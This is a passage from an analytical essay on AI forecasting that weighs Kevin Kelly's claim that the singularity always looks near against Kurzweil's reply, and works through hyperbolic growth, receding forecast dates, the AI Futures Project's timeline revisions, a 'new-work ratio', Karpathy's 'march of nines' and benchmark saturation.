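One year of faster progress can't show whether the feedback is strong enough for runaway acceleration. An average of 1.9 times the old pace fits a single step up in October 2025 as well as it fits a pace that climbed from 1.3 to 2.5 over the year and is still climbing. The next year's scores should be more informative. If Anthropic's index gains about as many points in the year to October 2027 as in the year before, with staff and computing power growing at their usual rates, then AI has made research faster in a lasting way without causing runaway acceleration. If the gain doubles again and the inputs have not grown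 any faster, the September estimate of the feedback was too low or is out of date.

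## Whether the singularity always looks near

Another year of Anthropic's scores may help show whether AI progress is running away. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks a singularity would look close in any year, whatever the scores were. He argued this against Kurzweil's book in a 2006 essay on his blog, The Technium. He reposted the essay in 2026 because people still believed they were living through a singularity, which he calls "an ongoing illusion".

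### The steep end of the chart

Suppose a quantity doubles every two years, and someone plots it over thirty years on ordinary axes. It grows about 33,000-fold, and the vertical axis has to fit the last value. Halfway across, the curve looks flat because it has climbed only about half of one per cent of the height. Half of the rise comes in the last two years, so the curve seems to shoot up at the right-hand edge.

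If the chart continues for another ten years, the quantity grows another 32-fold, so the vertical axis has to cover a larger range. The point that used to be at the top is now at 3 per cent of the height, where the curve looks flat, and the steep part has moved ten years to the right.

Philip Winston drew a series of exponential curves in a post called *The Singularity is Always Steep*, and Kelly added them to his essay. In the first drawing, progress appears to turn vertical thirty years from now. Winston then extends the curve ten years at a time, and each time the part that had looked vertical now looks flat. The last drawing has a logarithmic vertical axis, on which every doubling takes up the same height, so the curve becomes a straight line with no part steeper than another. Kelly concludes that every point on an exponential curve is as much a singularity as any other, which makes the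 word "meaningless".

He also applies the argument to a chart from Kurzweil's book called "Countdown to Singularity", which plots major events in biological and technological evolution. The horizontal axis gives how long ago each event happened, and the vertical axis gives how long it took for the next one to follow. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points lie near a straight line that slopes down towards the present. The chart stops about thirty years before Kurzweil's own time. Kevin Drum, who wrote for the *Washington Monthly*, extended the line to the present and found that the singularity seemed to be happening right then. Kelly adds that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the chart in 1800, it would have pointed to 1800. (Franklin had died ten years earlier, but the point stands.)

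### Kurzweil's reply

Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, conceded most of the mathematics. He agreed that exponential growth is smooth and "looks the same everywhere", and that the singularity is not a discrete event. He said he had never meant an infinite value, and that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole rather than its centre.

He defended the forecast by pointing to the effects of growth. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, doubled three times, from 10,000 nodes to 80,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later the network grew from 10 million nodes to 80 million. The two periods of growth look identical on a logarithmic chart, but the later one changed how people lived.

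Using a fixed level is a good answer to the claim that the singularity never comes, because a steady exponential crosses any such level on a definite date, however far the chart extends, and stays above it. Kurzweil's level was the computing power needed to reproduce the functions of the human brain, which he estimated in four ways at between 10^14 and 10^16 calculations per second. If the computing power that a given sum buys doubles every year, that hundredfold uncertainty moves the date by less than seven years.

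But the level has to come from evidence about brains, not from the growth curve. Computing power also isn't enough without the right software. Kurzweil expected researchers to work out the operating principles of the brain's several hundred regions "within about twenty years", a period that ended in May 2026, but neuroscientists are still far from doing so. He had said that studying the brain was only one possible source of intelligent algorithms, and AI companies have built their systems mostly by other means. The way he expected to reach his predicted date has failed so far, but the date could still prove right.

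Kelly also doubted that people are clever enough to start an intelligence explosion. A chimp is hundreds of times smarter than an ant, he wrote, but can't make a mind smarter than its own. People might be able to build minds, but not one that could build a still better mind. Kurzweil replied that chimps lack the prerequisites for technology, including a thumb that pivots in the right way, whereas people can already model parts of their own brains. In 2006 both arguments rested mostly on intuition. AI systems now do some of the work of improving their successors, which counts against the most pessimistic form of Kelly's doubt, though people still direct that work.

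Kelly has since narrowed his claim. A reader of the 2026 repost objected that a phase transition, in which the rules of a system change abruptly, has nothing to do with how steep a curve looks. Kelly replied that the reader was right and that he had conflated such a transition with an intelligence explosion. He now thinks a phase transition could come "any day now". His "never comes" therefore doesn't apply to a change of growth regime. (He also thinks that people inside such a change can't perceive it, which is a separate claim.)

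### Which curves have a date of their own

An exponential curve alone can't single out a date. If x = 2^(t/2), with t in years, then x grows 32-fold over any ten years. Moving along the curve is the same as multiplying x by a constant, which a change of units can undo. So someone who sees a piece of the curve without its dates and units can't tell which piece it is.

Kevin Kenny makes the same point in a comment under Felten's CITP post, and adds that people mostly perceive proportional change. Going from a clerk who made one ledger entry a minute to a machine that made a hundred a second was an enormous change, but another hundred operations a second would go unnoticed on a computer that already does billions. Kenny also notes that an exponential is not a hyperbola, a distinction Kelly's argument depends on.

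A hyperbola that becomes infinite at a date T has the formula x = C/(T − t), where C is a constant. With C = 100 and T = 2050, x is 2 in the year 2000, 4 in 2025, 10 in 2040 and 100 in 2049. Between 2000 and 2010 it rises by a quarter, but between 2030 and 2040 it doubles. Changing the units can't make those two decades look alike. The steep part also stays just before 2050, because this formula can't describe growth beyond that year.

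Kelly is therefore right about anyone who infers a singularity only from the shape of a steady exponential. His argument fails against Moravec's laws and the accelerating curve in the AI Futures Project's models, because stretching the chart doesn't change the dates they give. Those dates may still be wrong for other reasons.

Kelly thinks his argument covers the whole of history because he reads Kurzweil's charts as showing exponential growth since the beginning of the cosmos. But an ordinary exponential has a constant growth rate, and Christiano points out in another comment under the CITP post that the population growth rate rose over the long run from 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1 and then 1.

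### How the countdown chart chooses its date

The countdown chart differs because its pattern is closer to a hyperbola than to an exponential. A chronicler might list events from 1,024 years ago, 512 years ago, 256, 128 and so on, each half as old as the one before. The gap after each event is half the event's age, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. The gaps shrink to zero at the date the chronicler draws the chart, because the axis measures time back from that date. A chronicler who chose events the same way in 1800 would get the same line, ending in 1800.

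People do tend to make lists like this. A history book may give one chapter to the last fifty years and another to the thousand years before that, because recent events have left more records and interest readers more. The straight line could therefore come from how people choose events, even if the pace of events never changed.

A real singularity at some later date would also be hard to see on such a chart. If each gap is half the time left until 2045, and the chart is drawn in 2005, the gap for an event in 1005 is 520 years. With a singularity in 2005 it would be 500 years, which is almost the same point on a logarithmic axis. The difference is easy to see for an event in 1965, where the gap is 40 years instead of 20. Only the last few points would therefore show whether the singularity falls in 2045 or 2005, and Kurzweil's chart left out the last thirty years.

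Kelly goes too far when he writes in The Technium that any log-log graph will show a singularity at the present. Events that happen every ten years give a flat line, with no singularity. The apparent singularity requires both a list of events that gets denser towards the present and an axis that counts back from the present.

Kurzweil called Drum's extension "utterly invalid", and he was right that nobody should extend a line along a logarithmic time axis this way. He said the chart showed only that evolution had sped up. For extrapolation he recommended an ordinary time axis with the gaps between events on a logarithmic scale, as in another chart in his book. On those axes, gaps that halve at regular intervals form a straight line that never reaches zero, while gaps that shrink towards a real singularity form a curve that falls ever more steeply as its date approaches. This is a fair way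 to tell the two apart if the list of events is unbiased.

### Whether the date stays put

The hyperbola also gives a way to test a forecast before its date arrives. The growth rate, g, is the yearly increase as a share of current size.

1. The quantity is x = C/(T − t).
2. It grows at a speed of C/(T − t)².
3. Dividing the speed by x gives g = 1/(T − t).
4. Therefore the time left, T − t, is 1/g.

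If something on this curve grows by 2 per cent a year, the singularity is 1/0.02 = 50 years away. Ten years later the growth rate is 2.5 per cent and the singularity is 40 years away, so the calculation gives the same date.

Suppose that growth is really a steady 2 per cent and an analyst mistakes it for hyperbolic growth. The predicted singularity will always be fifty years away. In 2026 the analyst predicts it for 2076, and in 2036 for 2086. With a quantity that doubles every four months, as METR's time horizon has lately done by some estimates, the same mistake always puts the singularity just under six months away. Kelly's "traveling mirage" does occur in these cases, and the analyst can detect it by repeating the calculation and checking for a *receding date*, one that moves later by about a year for every year that passes.

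World population failed the test even more clearly, since its growth rates for 1960–74, 1974–87 and 1987–2011 put the singularity in about 2015, 2039 and 2070. The date moved later by more than a year per year because growth was slowing, as Alexander (2019) also notes in *1960*. The 2034 date in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* could be tested the same way. If adding another year of research papers moves the date to 2035, the singularity is probably an artifact of the method.

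The test can also wrongly suggest that a singularity will never be reached, because the formula 1/g assumes that speed rises with the square of size. If the exponent is 1.1 instead of 2, the time left is ten times as long, so 2 per cent growth means a singularity 500 years away. An analyst who uses 1/g will predict it in 50 years, and ten years later will get a date nine years later than the first.

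Plotting 1/g itself against time solves this problem. If the speed of growth is proportional to a fixed power of size, with an exponent above 1, then 1/g falls in a straight line and reaches zero on the true date of the singularity. Under steady exponential growth, it stays level.

An analyst can make the opposite mistake with the double exponential that Kurzweil sees in computing, which never reaches infinity. Suppose the growth rate, g, starts at 10 per cent a year and itself grows by 10 per cent a year. An analyst who estimates the time left as 1/g will at first put the singularity in year 10. After five years the estimate is year 11, after ten years it is nearly year 14, and after twenty it is year 21. The predicted date stays almost steady at first and later recedes by about a year per year.

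Noise makes this slower. If a singularity is fifty years away, growth rises from 2 per cent to only 2.5 per cent over the next ten years, while steady growth stays at 2 per cent. Economic growth varies by more than half a percentage point from one year to the next, so a few years of data do little to distinguish the two.

### Why an honest forecast can recede

Few people who forecast AI calculate 1/g. They combine trends, judgement and guesses about what a machine would need, so a receding date doesn't prove they made the analyst's mistake.

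Suppose a forecaster thinks an event has a 5 per cent chance of happening in any given year. The *median date*, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is about thirteen and a half years away. If a year passes without the event and nothing else changes, the median date is still thirteen and a half years away. It moves back a year every year, even though the forecaster has reasoned correctly. Similarly, an unstable atom's expected remaining life is the same however long it has lasted, but the atom eventually decays.

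A predicted date that keeps receding doesn't imply that the singularity will never happen. A long wait is, however, evidence against an estimate of 5 per cent a year. If Good's ultraintelligent machine had had a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year since 1965, there would have been less than a 5 per cent chance of still waiting for it in 2026.

A predicted date that doesn't change may also mean little, because the forecaster may simply be repeating it. The unchanged date supports the forecast if the forecaster recalculated it from new data and got the same answer.

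### The record of dates

The table compares earlier and later forecasts, with the year each was made in brackets. AI Impacts is a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, and Metaculus is a website that pools its users' predictions. The dates for AI Impacts, Metaculus, Kokotajlo and Lifland are medians. An automated coder is a system that an AI company would keep even if keeping it meant firing all its human software engineers.

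| Forecaster | Event | Earlier forecast | Later forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000 (1965) | None | Missed |
| Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 (1993) | None | Still open |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 (2005) | 2029 (2025) | Held |
| Kurzweil | Singularity | 2045 (2005) | 2045 (2025) | Held |
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines better than people at every task | 2061 (2016) | 2047 (2023) | 14 years earlier |
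| Metaculus | First general AI system | 2031 (December 2024) | October 2032 (July 2026) | One to two years later |
| Kokotajlo | Automated coder | Late 2029 (January 2026) | November 2027 (August 2026) | About two years earlier |
| Lifland | Automated coder | Early 2032 (January 2026) | January 2030 (August 2026) | About two years earlier |
| Lifland | Superhuman AI researcher | About 2030 (before November 2026) | 2027 (November 2026) | About three years earlier |

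Writers judge Vinge by two different deadlines. Telling the Future's *Is This the Singularity?* uses the thirty years he gave at the start of his 1993 essay, and notes that they ended a few years ago. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* uses his range of 2005 to 2030, which has not yet run out. Vinge, who died in 2024, took the possibility of being wrong seriously. In a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, he imagined people finally having time to redo a century of "really crummy software".

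Kurzweil's dates are the clearest exception to "always near". According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he still expects AI to be able to do everything a person can by 2029, and human intelligence to increase a billionfold by 2045 as people merge with machines. His predicted singularity was forty years away when his book came out and is nineteen years away now, because he has not moved the date. This is only modest evidence that he is right, since nothing has yet forced him to give up either date. The same source reports that in 2010 he rated his own accuracy at 86 per cent, while some independent estimates were much lower.

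Quiggin (2026), in *The Singularity has been postponed*, puts the sceptical view in his subtitle, "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". People have long promised fusion power within a few decades. But most of the post is his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, first published on Crooked Timber as *Singularity draft review* (2005), and it offers no new calculation to support the twenty years. Despite the post's title, Kurzweil did not postpone his forecast. Six weeks after the post, Quiggin wrote that "no one can tell for sure" whether superintelligent agents were coming.

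In his 2005 review, Quiggin also noted that people had often predicted the end of Moore's law, usually because of some apparently unavoidable physical limit, and that industry plans at the time reached only two or three generations ahead. Predicted dates for the end of progress can slip too, so if a slipping date were enough to discredit a prediction, it would discredit the predictions of some sceptics as well as those of enthusiasts.

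*How We're Predicting AI — or Failing To* (2012), by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, provides better support for the joke. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, made between 1950 and 2012. More than a third placed it between 15 and 25 years after the prediction. Experts and amateurs gave similar answers, and predictions that had already failed were similar to those still open. Predicting AI in about twenty years is therefore common, but most of the predictions fell outside that range. Because they came from different people in different decades, they also can't show how often any one person postponed a date.

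Armstrong and Sotala checked another suspicion, which Kelly had popularised as the Maes-Garreau law. It holds that people place the technology they hope for just before the end of their own lives. They found no evidence for it in their data. (Kurzweil would be 97 in 2045.)

The predicted date has moved closer in the AI Impacts surveys. Researchers in 2016 expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2061, and those in 2022 said about 2060. In 2023 the median was 2047, about 13 years earlier, according to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Katja Grace and colleagues, 2024). ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, but the answers also depended heavily on the question. When the 2023 survey asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the median was 2116. The two questions describe nearly the same ability, yet the 69-year gap between their answers is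 larger than any revision in the table.

Metaculus is the only forecaster in the table whose date has moved later. Its median for the first general AI system was 2031 in December 2024 and October 2032 in July 2026, so it slipped by roughly as much time as had passed. But in 2020 the median was about fifty years away, and it then moved decades earlier. Whether the date seems to recede therefore depends largely on the starting year.

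### How the AI Futures Project changed its dates

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts more often than anyone else in the table and explained why each time. After publishing *AI 2027*, it moved its dates later. The AI writer Gary Marcus announced the change in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, and several newspapers reported it.

The group complained in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that some newspapers had compared its old most likely year with its new median. The median is usually later, because a forecast can have a longer tail of late dates than of early ones. In August 2026, for example, Lifland gave a 10 per cent chance of an automated coder by June 2027, a 50 per cent chance by January 2030 and a 90 per cent chance by October 2070. Comparing a most likely year with a median can therefore suggest a postponement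 even if the forecast hasn't changed. The group did push its forecast back, but by less than the headlines suggested.

Then the dates started to move earlier. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their dates for the automated coder about a year and a half earlier, partly because new models had kept up the fast trend in METR's time horizon. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At a steady doubling time of four months, the lower requirement alone accounts for about six months of the revision.

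By August the group was also using other methods, since nobody knew which time horizon an automated coder would need. The simplest one in Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, starts from how much AI speeds up software engineers. Kokotajlo's central estimates were that engineers worked twice as fast with AI, and that an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. He expected the speed-up minus 1 to double every five months. Growing from 1 to 19 takes about four and a quarter doublings, so his estimates put the automated coder in May 2028.

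This calculation is an exponential with a threshold, and Kelly's argument doesn't apply to it. Readers can also check it along the way. If Kokotajlo's estimates are right, the speed-up should be about threefold in January 2027 and fivefold in June. If it is still twofold in June, the predicted date will have moved back ten months over a ten-month period.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that all six of them now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed AI down. They meant roughly the point at which a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human team without AI. Lifland's previous median had been about 2030, according to Zvi in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

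The largest single reason was METR's assessment of Anthropic, which the group used to estimate that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of this happening by November at less than 4 per cent. Such a surprise is a reason both to change the date and to trust the model less. The group looked for what had gone wrong with the model but reached no firm conclusion.

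It then extrapolated in several ways and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the methods rely on figures about one company, Anthropic, including its staff's reports of their own productivity. If those figures are misleading, most of the dates are wrong.

Naam uses data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to reach a different view in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. From June to October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems could complete with an 80 per cent success rate grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied, and the gap was widening. He uses little data from Anthropic, which has not published the same kind of detail. He and the AI Futures Project could therefore both be describing their evidence accurately, and would then disagree about whether benchmark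 coding or messy work in a company is the better guide. Zvi's view falls between theirs. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028, provided nobody slowed down.

Dates that keep moving earlier don't fit Kelly's mirage, but they aren't a sign of a finite-time singularity either. If forecasters use the right law, new data should move their dates in both directions and leave them about the same on average. Four revisions in eighteen months, by up to several years and with a change of direction, mostly show how uncertain these dates are.

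### Human-level AI and the singularity

Kurzweil's 2045 is the only date in the table for a singularity. The other dates are for machines that match or surpass people at coding, at AI research or at everything. Earlier dates for such machines bring a singularity closer only if it would follow soon after them, and forecasters disagree about whether it would.

Vinge expected the human era to end shortly after people could create superhuman intelligence. The AI Futures Project now gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028, which would be within a year or so of the superhuman researcher. Kurzweil leaves sixteen years between human-level AI and the singularity. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey of researchers, the median answer was a 10 per cent chance that machines would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of human-level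 AI, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty.

Some people have stopped giving a future date. Marcus writes in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Elon Musk has been saying since 2017 that the singularity is here or about to arrive, and that neither Musk nor Altman has defined it. Musk's repeated claim is a clear example of what Kelly described, and the receding-date test can't correct it because there is no calculation to repeat. Kurzweil's dates will be easier to judge, at least in part. He will have missed the first if human-level AI hasn't arrived by the end of 2029, but even if it has, his forecast for 2045 will still be open.

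## Whether each step closer reveals more work

A predicted date can also slip because the amount of work keeps growing. People trying to build a machine that matches human intelligence finish a good part of the work, then find tasks that nobody had listed at the start. A commenter on Marcus's post about Musk and Altman complained that every new AI capability "arrives with another layer of compute, complexity, cost, and babysitting".

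As an argument that people will never reach the goal, this has four steps:

1. Progress towards the goal uncovers tasks that nobody had seen before.
2. This happens at every stage.
3. The new tasks are at least as large as the ones just completed.
4. So people never reach the goal.

Step 1 is plausible from ordinary experience, such as renovating an old house. The argument depends mostly on step 3, which people who make it tend to leave out. Endless new tasks can still add up to a finite amount of work if they shrink fast enough, just as the stages of Zeno's race add up to a finite distance.

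### Endless questions

Immanuel Kant wrote in 1783 that every answer drawn from experience raises a new question, which also needs an answer. He thought that mathematicians and scientists could therefore go on making discoveries forever and would never complete their work. He didn't infer that any particular discovery was out of reach.

In *A paradox of cognition*, the American philosopher Nicholas Rescher (2014) credits Kant with this observation and adds that the more people know, the more clearly they see how much they don't. He also turned it into a principle about science, "erotetic propagation" (erotetic means "to do with questions"). According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nicholas Rescher*, he held that each newly answered question supplies a presupposition for at least one more. For example, nobody could ask how the parts of an atom are arranged until physicists had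 found that atoms have parts. First Things' *What Science Cannot Know* quotes Rescher's explanation that people can't ask questions that go beyond their concepts. On this view, some of the new work could not have been on the original list.

Rescher's principle resembles step 3 because it implies that the number of open questions never falls. But it doesn't cover how much effort each question takes or whether anyone needs the answer. Someone who works out a digit of π can always ask for the next one, yet NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory uses fifteen decimal places to navigate spacecraft between planets.

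He also proposed a law of diminishing returns, in which knowledge grows only as the logarithm of information. Each tenfold increase in information then adds the same amount of knowledge. If information grows exponentially, knowledge grows at a constant rate, which is much slower, but knowledge still eventually passes any fixed level.

Rescher's view of science counts against any claim that machines will never do some particular thing. He held that any attempt to state in advance what science can't do "is destined to come to grief" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Nicholas Rescher*).

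### The complexity brake

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves made a similar argument against Kurzweil in a 2011 article for *MIT Technology Review*. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their central claim, that understanding the structure of the human brain "is getting harder as we learn more", which they called the "complexity brake".

AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* breaks the argument into premises. Human-level AI needs software as well as fast hardware. Getting the software would require understanding the brain in detail, copying a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. The complexity brake slows both people trying to understand the brain and AI researchers starting from scratch. Copying fails for a related reason, because even a very good scan is not a working model until people know how the scanned parts behave.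 Allen and Greaves concluded that human-level AI would not arrive by 2045.

AI Impacts thought the evidence too qualitative to settle the matter. Slow progress and a lot of remaining work don't show that people will miss a particular date, unless someone measures both the pace and the work left.

Others attacked the premises, including Cannon (2011), who objected in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that people can scan, model and simulate systems they don't understand. Allen and Greaves had partly anticipated this objection with their point about scans, and neither side could say how much understanding of the parts would be enough.

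Kurzweil's main answer to Allen, in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), was that the brain can't contain more design information than the genome. He put the genome at about 50 million bytes after compression, with roughly half of that concerned with the brain. Many software systems are larger. If he is right, step 2 of the argument fails for the brain, because a finite design can't keep revealing new parts forever.

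But a small design can still take an enormous amount of work to understand. The rules of chess fit on a page, and people have studied the game for centuries without exhausting it. Kurzweil's figure limits the size of the brain's design, but not the time needed to work out what the design does.

Neuroscientists did keep finding new complexity, as Allen and Greaves expected, but AI companies needed rather little of it, and they don't fully understand the systems they have built either. The four-step argument therefore has a gap: people must actually need the new tasks to reach the goal. A detour that gets longer as one explores it is no obstacle to someone on another road. (Allen and Greaves could still be right about 2045.)

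### How much new work is too much

The *new-work ratio*, written b, is the number of units of previously unseen work that each completed unit reveals. Suppose that a project begins with a list of 100 days' work and that b is 0.5. When people finish the list, they have found another 50 days' work. Finishing that reveals 25 days more, then 12.5, and so on. If W is the work on the first list and b is below 1, the total, T, follows in four lines:

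1. The rounds add up to T = W + bW + b²W + …
2. Multiplying by b gives bT = bW + b²W + b³W + …
3. Subtracting the second line from the first leaves T − bT = W.
4. Therefore T = W/(1 − b).

If each day of finished work reveals half a day of new work, a ratio of 0.5, the total is twice what people saw at the start. At 0.9 it is ten times as much, and at 0.99 a hundred times. At 1, people who finish 100 days' work always have another 100 to do. At 1.1 they have 110, then 121, and the list grows without limit. Working faster finishes each round sooner but doesn't reduce the amount of work.

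It is hard to tell from one round of work which case applies. If b is 0.9, someone who has worked for 100 days on a 100-day project has 90 days left, which feels much the same as the 100 days left if b is 1. Managers could estimate b by recording which tasks were on the original list. If they have finished 80 of the original 100 days' work and 70 days' work remains, 50 of those 70 days are new work, so b is 50/80, or 0.625. At that rate, finishing will take about 187 more days.

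When b is close to 1, even a good estimate of it is not much use for predicting the total. If b is 0.95, give or take 0.04, the total is between 11 and 100 times the first list. Growth laws with an exponent near 1 have the same problem.

The ratio may also change over time. It may be well above 1 early in a new field, when people are still finding out what the problem is, and fall later. Step 3 requires it to stay at 1 or more indefinitely, but Allen and Greaves gave no measurement of it at any stage.

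The conclusion can be true even when step 3 is false. Suppose each round takes 100 days divided by its number, so the first takes 100 days, the second 50, the third 33.3 and so on. Every round is shorter than the last, but the total has no upper limit, because the ratio of each round to the one before it rises towards 1. People would never finish. After a thousand rounds, though, they would have worked for about 749 days and the next round would take only a tenth of a day, so few of them would mind that work remained.

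"Large" in step 3 can also refer to the number of tasks or to the time they take, and if the worker improves, the number can rise while the time falls. If each round has a tenth more tasks than the last but the worker gets one and a half times as fast, each round takes about 73 per cent as long as the one before. After ten rounds the list is 2.6 times as long as at the start, and the worker finishes it in 4.5 per cent of the original time. A self-improving machine could therefore have more tasks in each round and still finish each round sooner. Whether it could keep improving at that pace depends on the returns to research, not on the number of tasks.

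Naam once argued that designing more intelligent minds would get harder faster than AIs got better at it. Gwern quotes his example, in which the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. An AI twice as intelligent as the team that built it could then design a successor only about 1.41 (the square root of 2) times as intelligent as the team, or about 70 per cent as intelligent as itself.

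But this assumes that a team with an intelligence of 1 can design a mind of at most 1, even though the team in the example designed a mind of 2. Given that result, the AI could build a successor of 2.83 in the same time. Later generations would reach 3.36 and 3.67, and none would pass 4. Naam is still right that there is no runaway growth, but the ceiling depends heavily on his exponent. With an exponent of 1.1 instead of 2, the ceiling is 2,048 times the original team's intelligence.

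### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who led Tesla's work on self-driving from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress in reliability is a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time has one nine, 99 per cent is two nines, and 99.9 per cent is three. Karpathy said each nine takes the same amount of work as the last. His team at Tesla got through two or three of them in about five years.

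He had reason to distrust demonstrations. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had a self-driving truck in 1986, and around 2014 he rode through Palo Alto in an early Waymo car that drove perfectly. He thought then that self-driving was very close, but in 2025 he still didn't consider it finished.

In Karpathy's account the new-work ratio is exactly 1, because each nine of reliability is followed by another that takes the same amount of work. The list of remaining work never gets shorter, and nobody ever builds a car that cannot fail. Yet every nine cuts the failures to a tenth of what they were. Each halving of the failures also takes a fixed amount of work. Ten halvings raise reliability from zero to 99.9 per cent, and another ten raise it to 99.9999 per cent. On the arctan curve, where each halving takes twice as much work as the last, the twentieth alone would take over 500,000 times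 as much as the first.

So even a ratio of 1 is compatible with reaching any standard short of perfection. Patel mentioned that a human driver makes a mistake about once every 400,000 miles. Counted by the mile, that is between five and six nines. At the pace Karpathy remembered from Tesla, a team starting from nothing would need roughly nine to fourteen years to match it. (Karpathy didn't say what his nines measured, so this is only an illustration.)

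An older version makes the work grow much faster. Skepticblog's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010) suggested that for some technologies each 1 per cent improvement might be ten times as difficult as the one before. The author said the figures were symbolic, but his example was speech recognition, whose later history is a fair test of the idea. In 2011 Microsoft researchers used neural networks to cut the share of words that a system got wrong in recorded telephone calls from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. In 2016 they reported 5.9 per cent, about the same as professional transcribers. If each further point had been ten times as hard, the twelve points gained after 2011 would have made the task about a trillion times harder. The author may have been right about the methods used in 2010, but researchers later changed them.

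Karpathy's claim that each nine takes a constant amount of work could be wrong in the same way, in either direction. Patel suggested that self-driving took so long partly because engineers had to build perception and common sense from scratch, which language models now provide. Taking AI into a new job might then be more like taking an existing self-driving car to a new city. Karpathy wasn't sure how much of this came without extra work. He pointed out that driving is one of thousands of things people do, and if each needs its own march of nines, the total work is very large even though every march reaches a usable standard.

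He also listed work that has nothing to do with nines. The cars must earn back their cost, insurers and courts must decide how to treat them, and someone must deal with pedestrians who put traffic cones on them. He suspected that people in remote control centres were doing more of the work than passengers realised, though he admitted he didn't know Waymo's arrangements. If he is right, some of the human work has moved to those centres, and a count of empty driving seats would miss it.

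### Hidden work and moved goals

When people say a goal is further away than it looked, they have either found work it always required or changed the goal. The four-step argument is about such hidden work. Changing the goal can also keep it out of reach, but then the people who define it are the reason.

The best-known case of a moved goal is the *AI effect*, the tendency to stop counting a task as evidence of intelligence once a machine can do it. The historian Pamela McCorduck called it an "odd paradox" of the field. Reading printed text, recognising speech and playing chess all once seemed to require intelligence, but each came to look like ordinary computation after engineers solved it. In a popular saying, AI is whatever machines haven't done yet. By that definition, nobody could ever achieve AI, no matter what machines could do.

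Some changes of this kind are fair. In 1958 Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon wrote that whoever built a successful chess machine would seem to have reached the core of human intellect. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, largely by searching huge numbers of positions, but it could only play chess. People who then stopped treating chess as a test of general intelligence still wanted what they had always wanted, a machine that could think about many things, but they had learned that chess was a bad test for one.

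Two people can also disagree about whether a goal has moved because they never shared it. Karpathy thinks it will take a decade to build AI agents that one could employ like an intern. Willison (2025) noted in *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* that he had accepted 2025 as "the year of agents" only the day before. Karpathy was using a more demanding definition of an agent, so both could have been right about the same software.

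Writing the goal down in advance makes it easier to tell the difference. Marcus did this in a bet against the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which lists ten tasks that an AI as good as the best people should be able to do. Eighteen months later, he judged that current systems could do at most two of them. He is a party to the bet and did the counting himself, but the list was fixed beforehand, so he could not have added the remaining tasks after seeing what the machines could do.

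### What happened to the benchmarks

AI benchmarks are also written lists, and scores on several have risen from very low to near the maximum in a short time. The table gives an early and a later score for five of them.

| Benchmark | Task | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Find the rule behind a grid puzzle from a few examples | 0% (GPT-3, 2020) | 98% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
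| ARC-AGI-2 | Harder puzzles of the same kind | Single figures (March 2025) | 77% (Gemini 3.1 Pro, February 2026) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Learn to play small games without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 62.7% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Solve research-level mathematics problems | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fix real faults in open-source software | 33% (GPT-4o, August 2024) | 81% (Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025) |

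The ARC puzzles seem at first to be a clear example of work that keeps reappearing. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published the first set in 2019, and AI systems took about five years to solve half of it. His organisation, ARC Prize, released a second set, on which the best systems again scored almost nothing, and then a third set a year later.

ARC-AGI-2 kept the format of the first set and the requirement that ordinary people could solve every puzzle. Systems that did well on the first set but failed the second had evidently not learned what the puzzles were meant to test, so this was work left over from the old goal. ARC-AGI-3 is harder to classify. A player has to explore, work out the game's aim and plan several moves ahead, none of which the grid puzzles required. If the goal was a machine that solves grid puzzles, it had been met, and the games are a new goal. But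 Chollet had wanted to measure how efficiently a system learns unfamiliar things. In 2024, before either successor came out, he said that AGI would have arrived when nobody could still devise tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI. By that standard, both successors uncovered hidden work.

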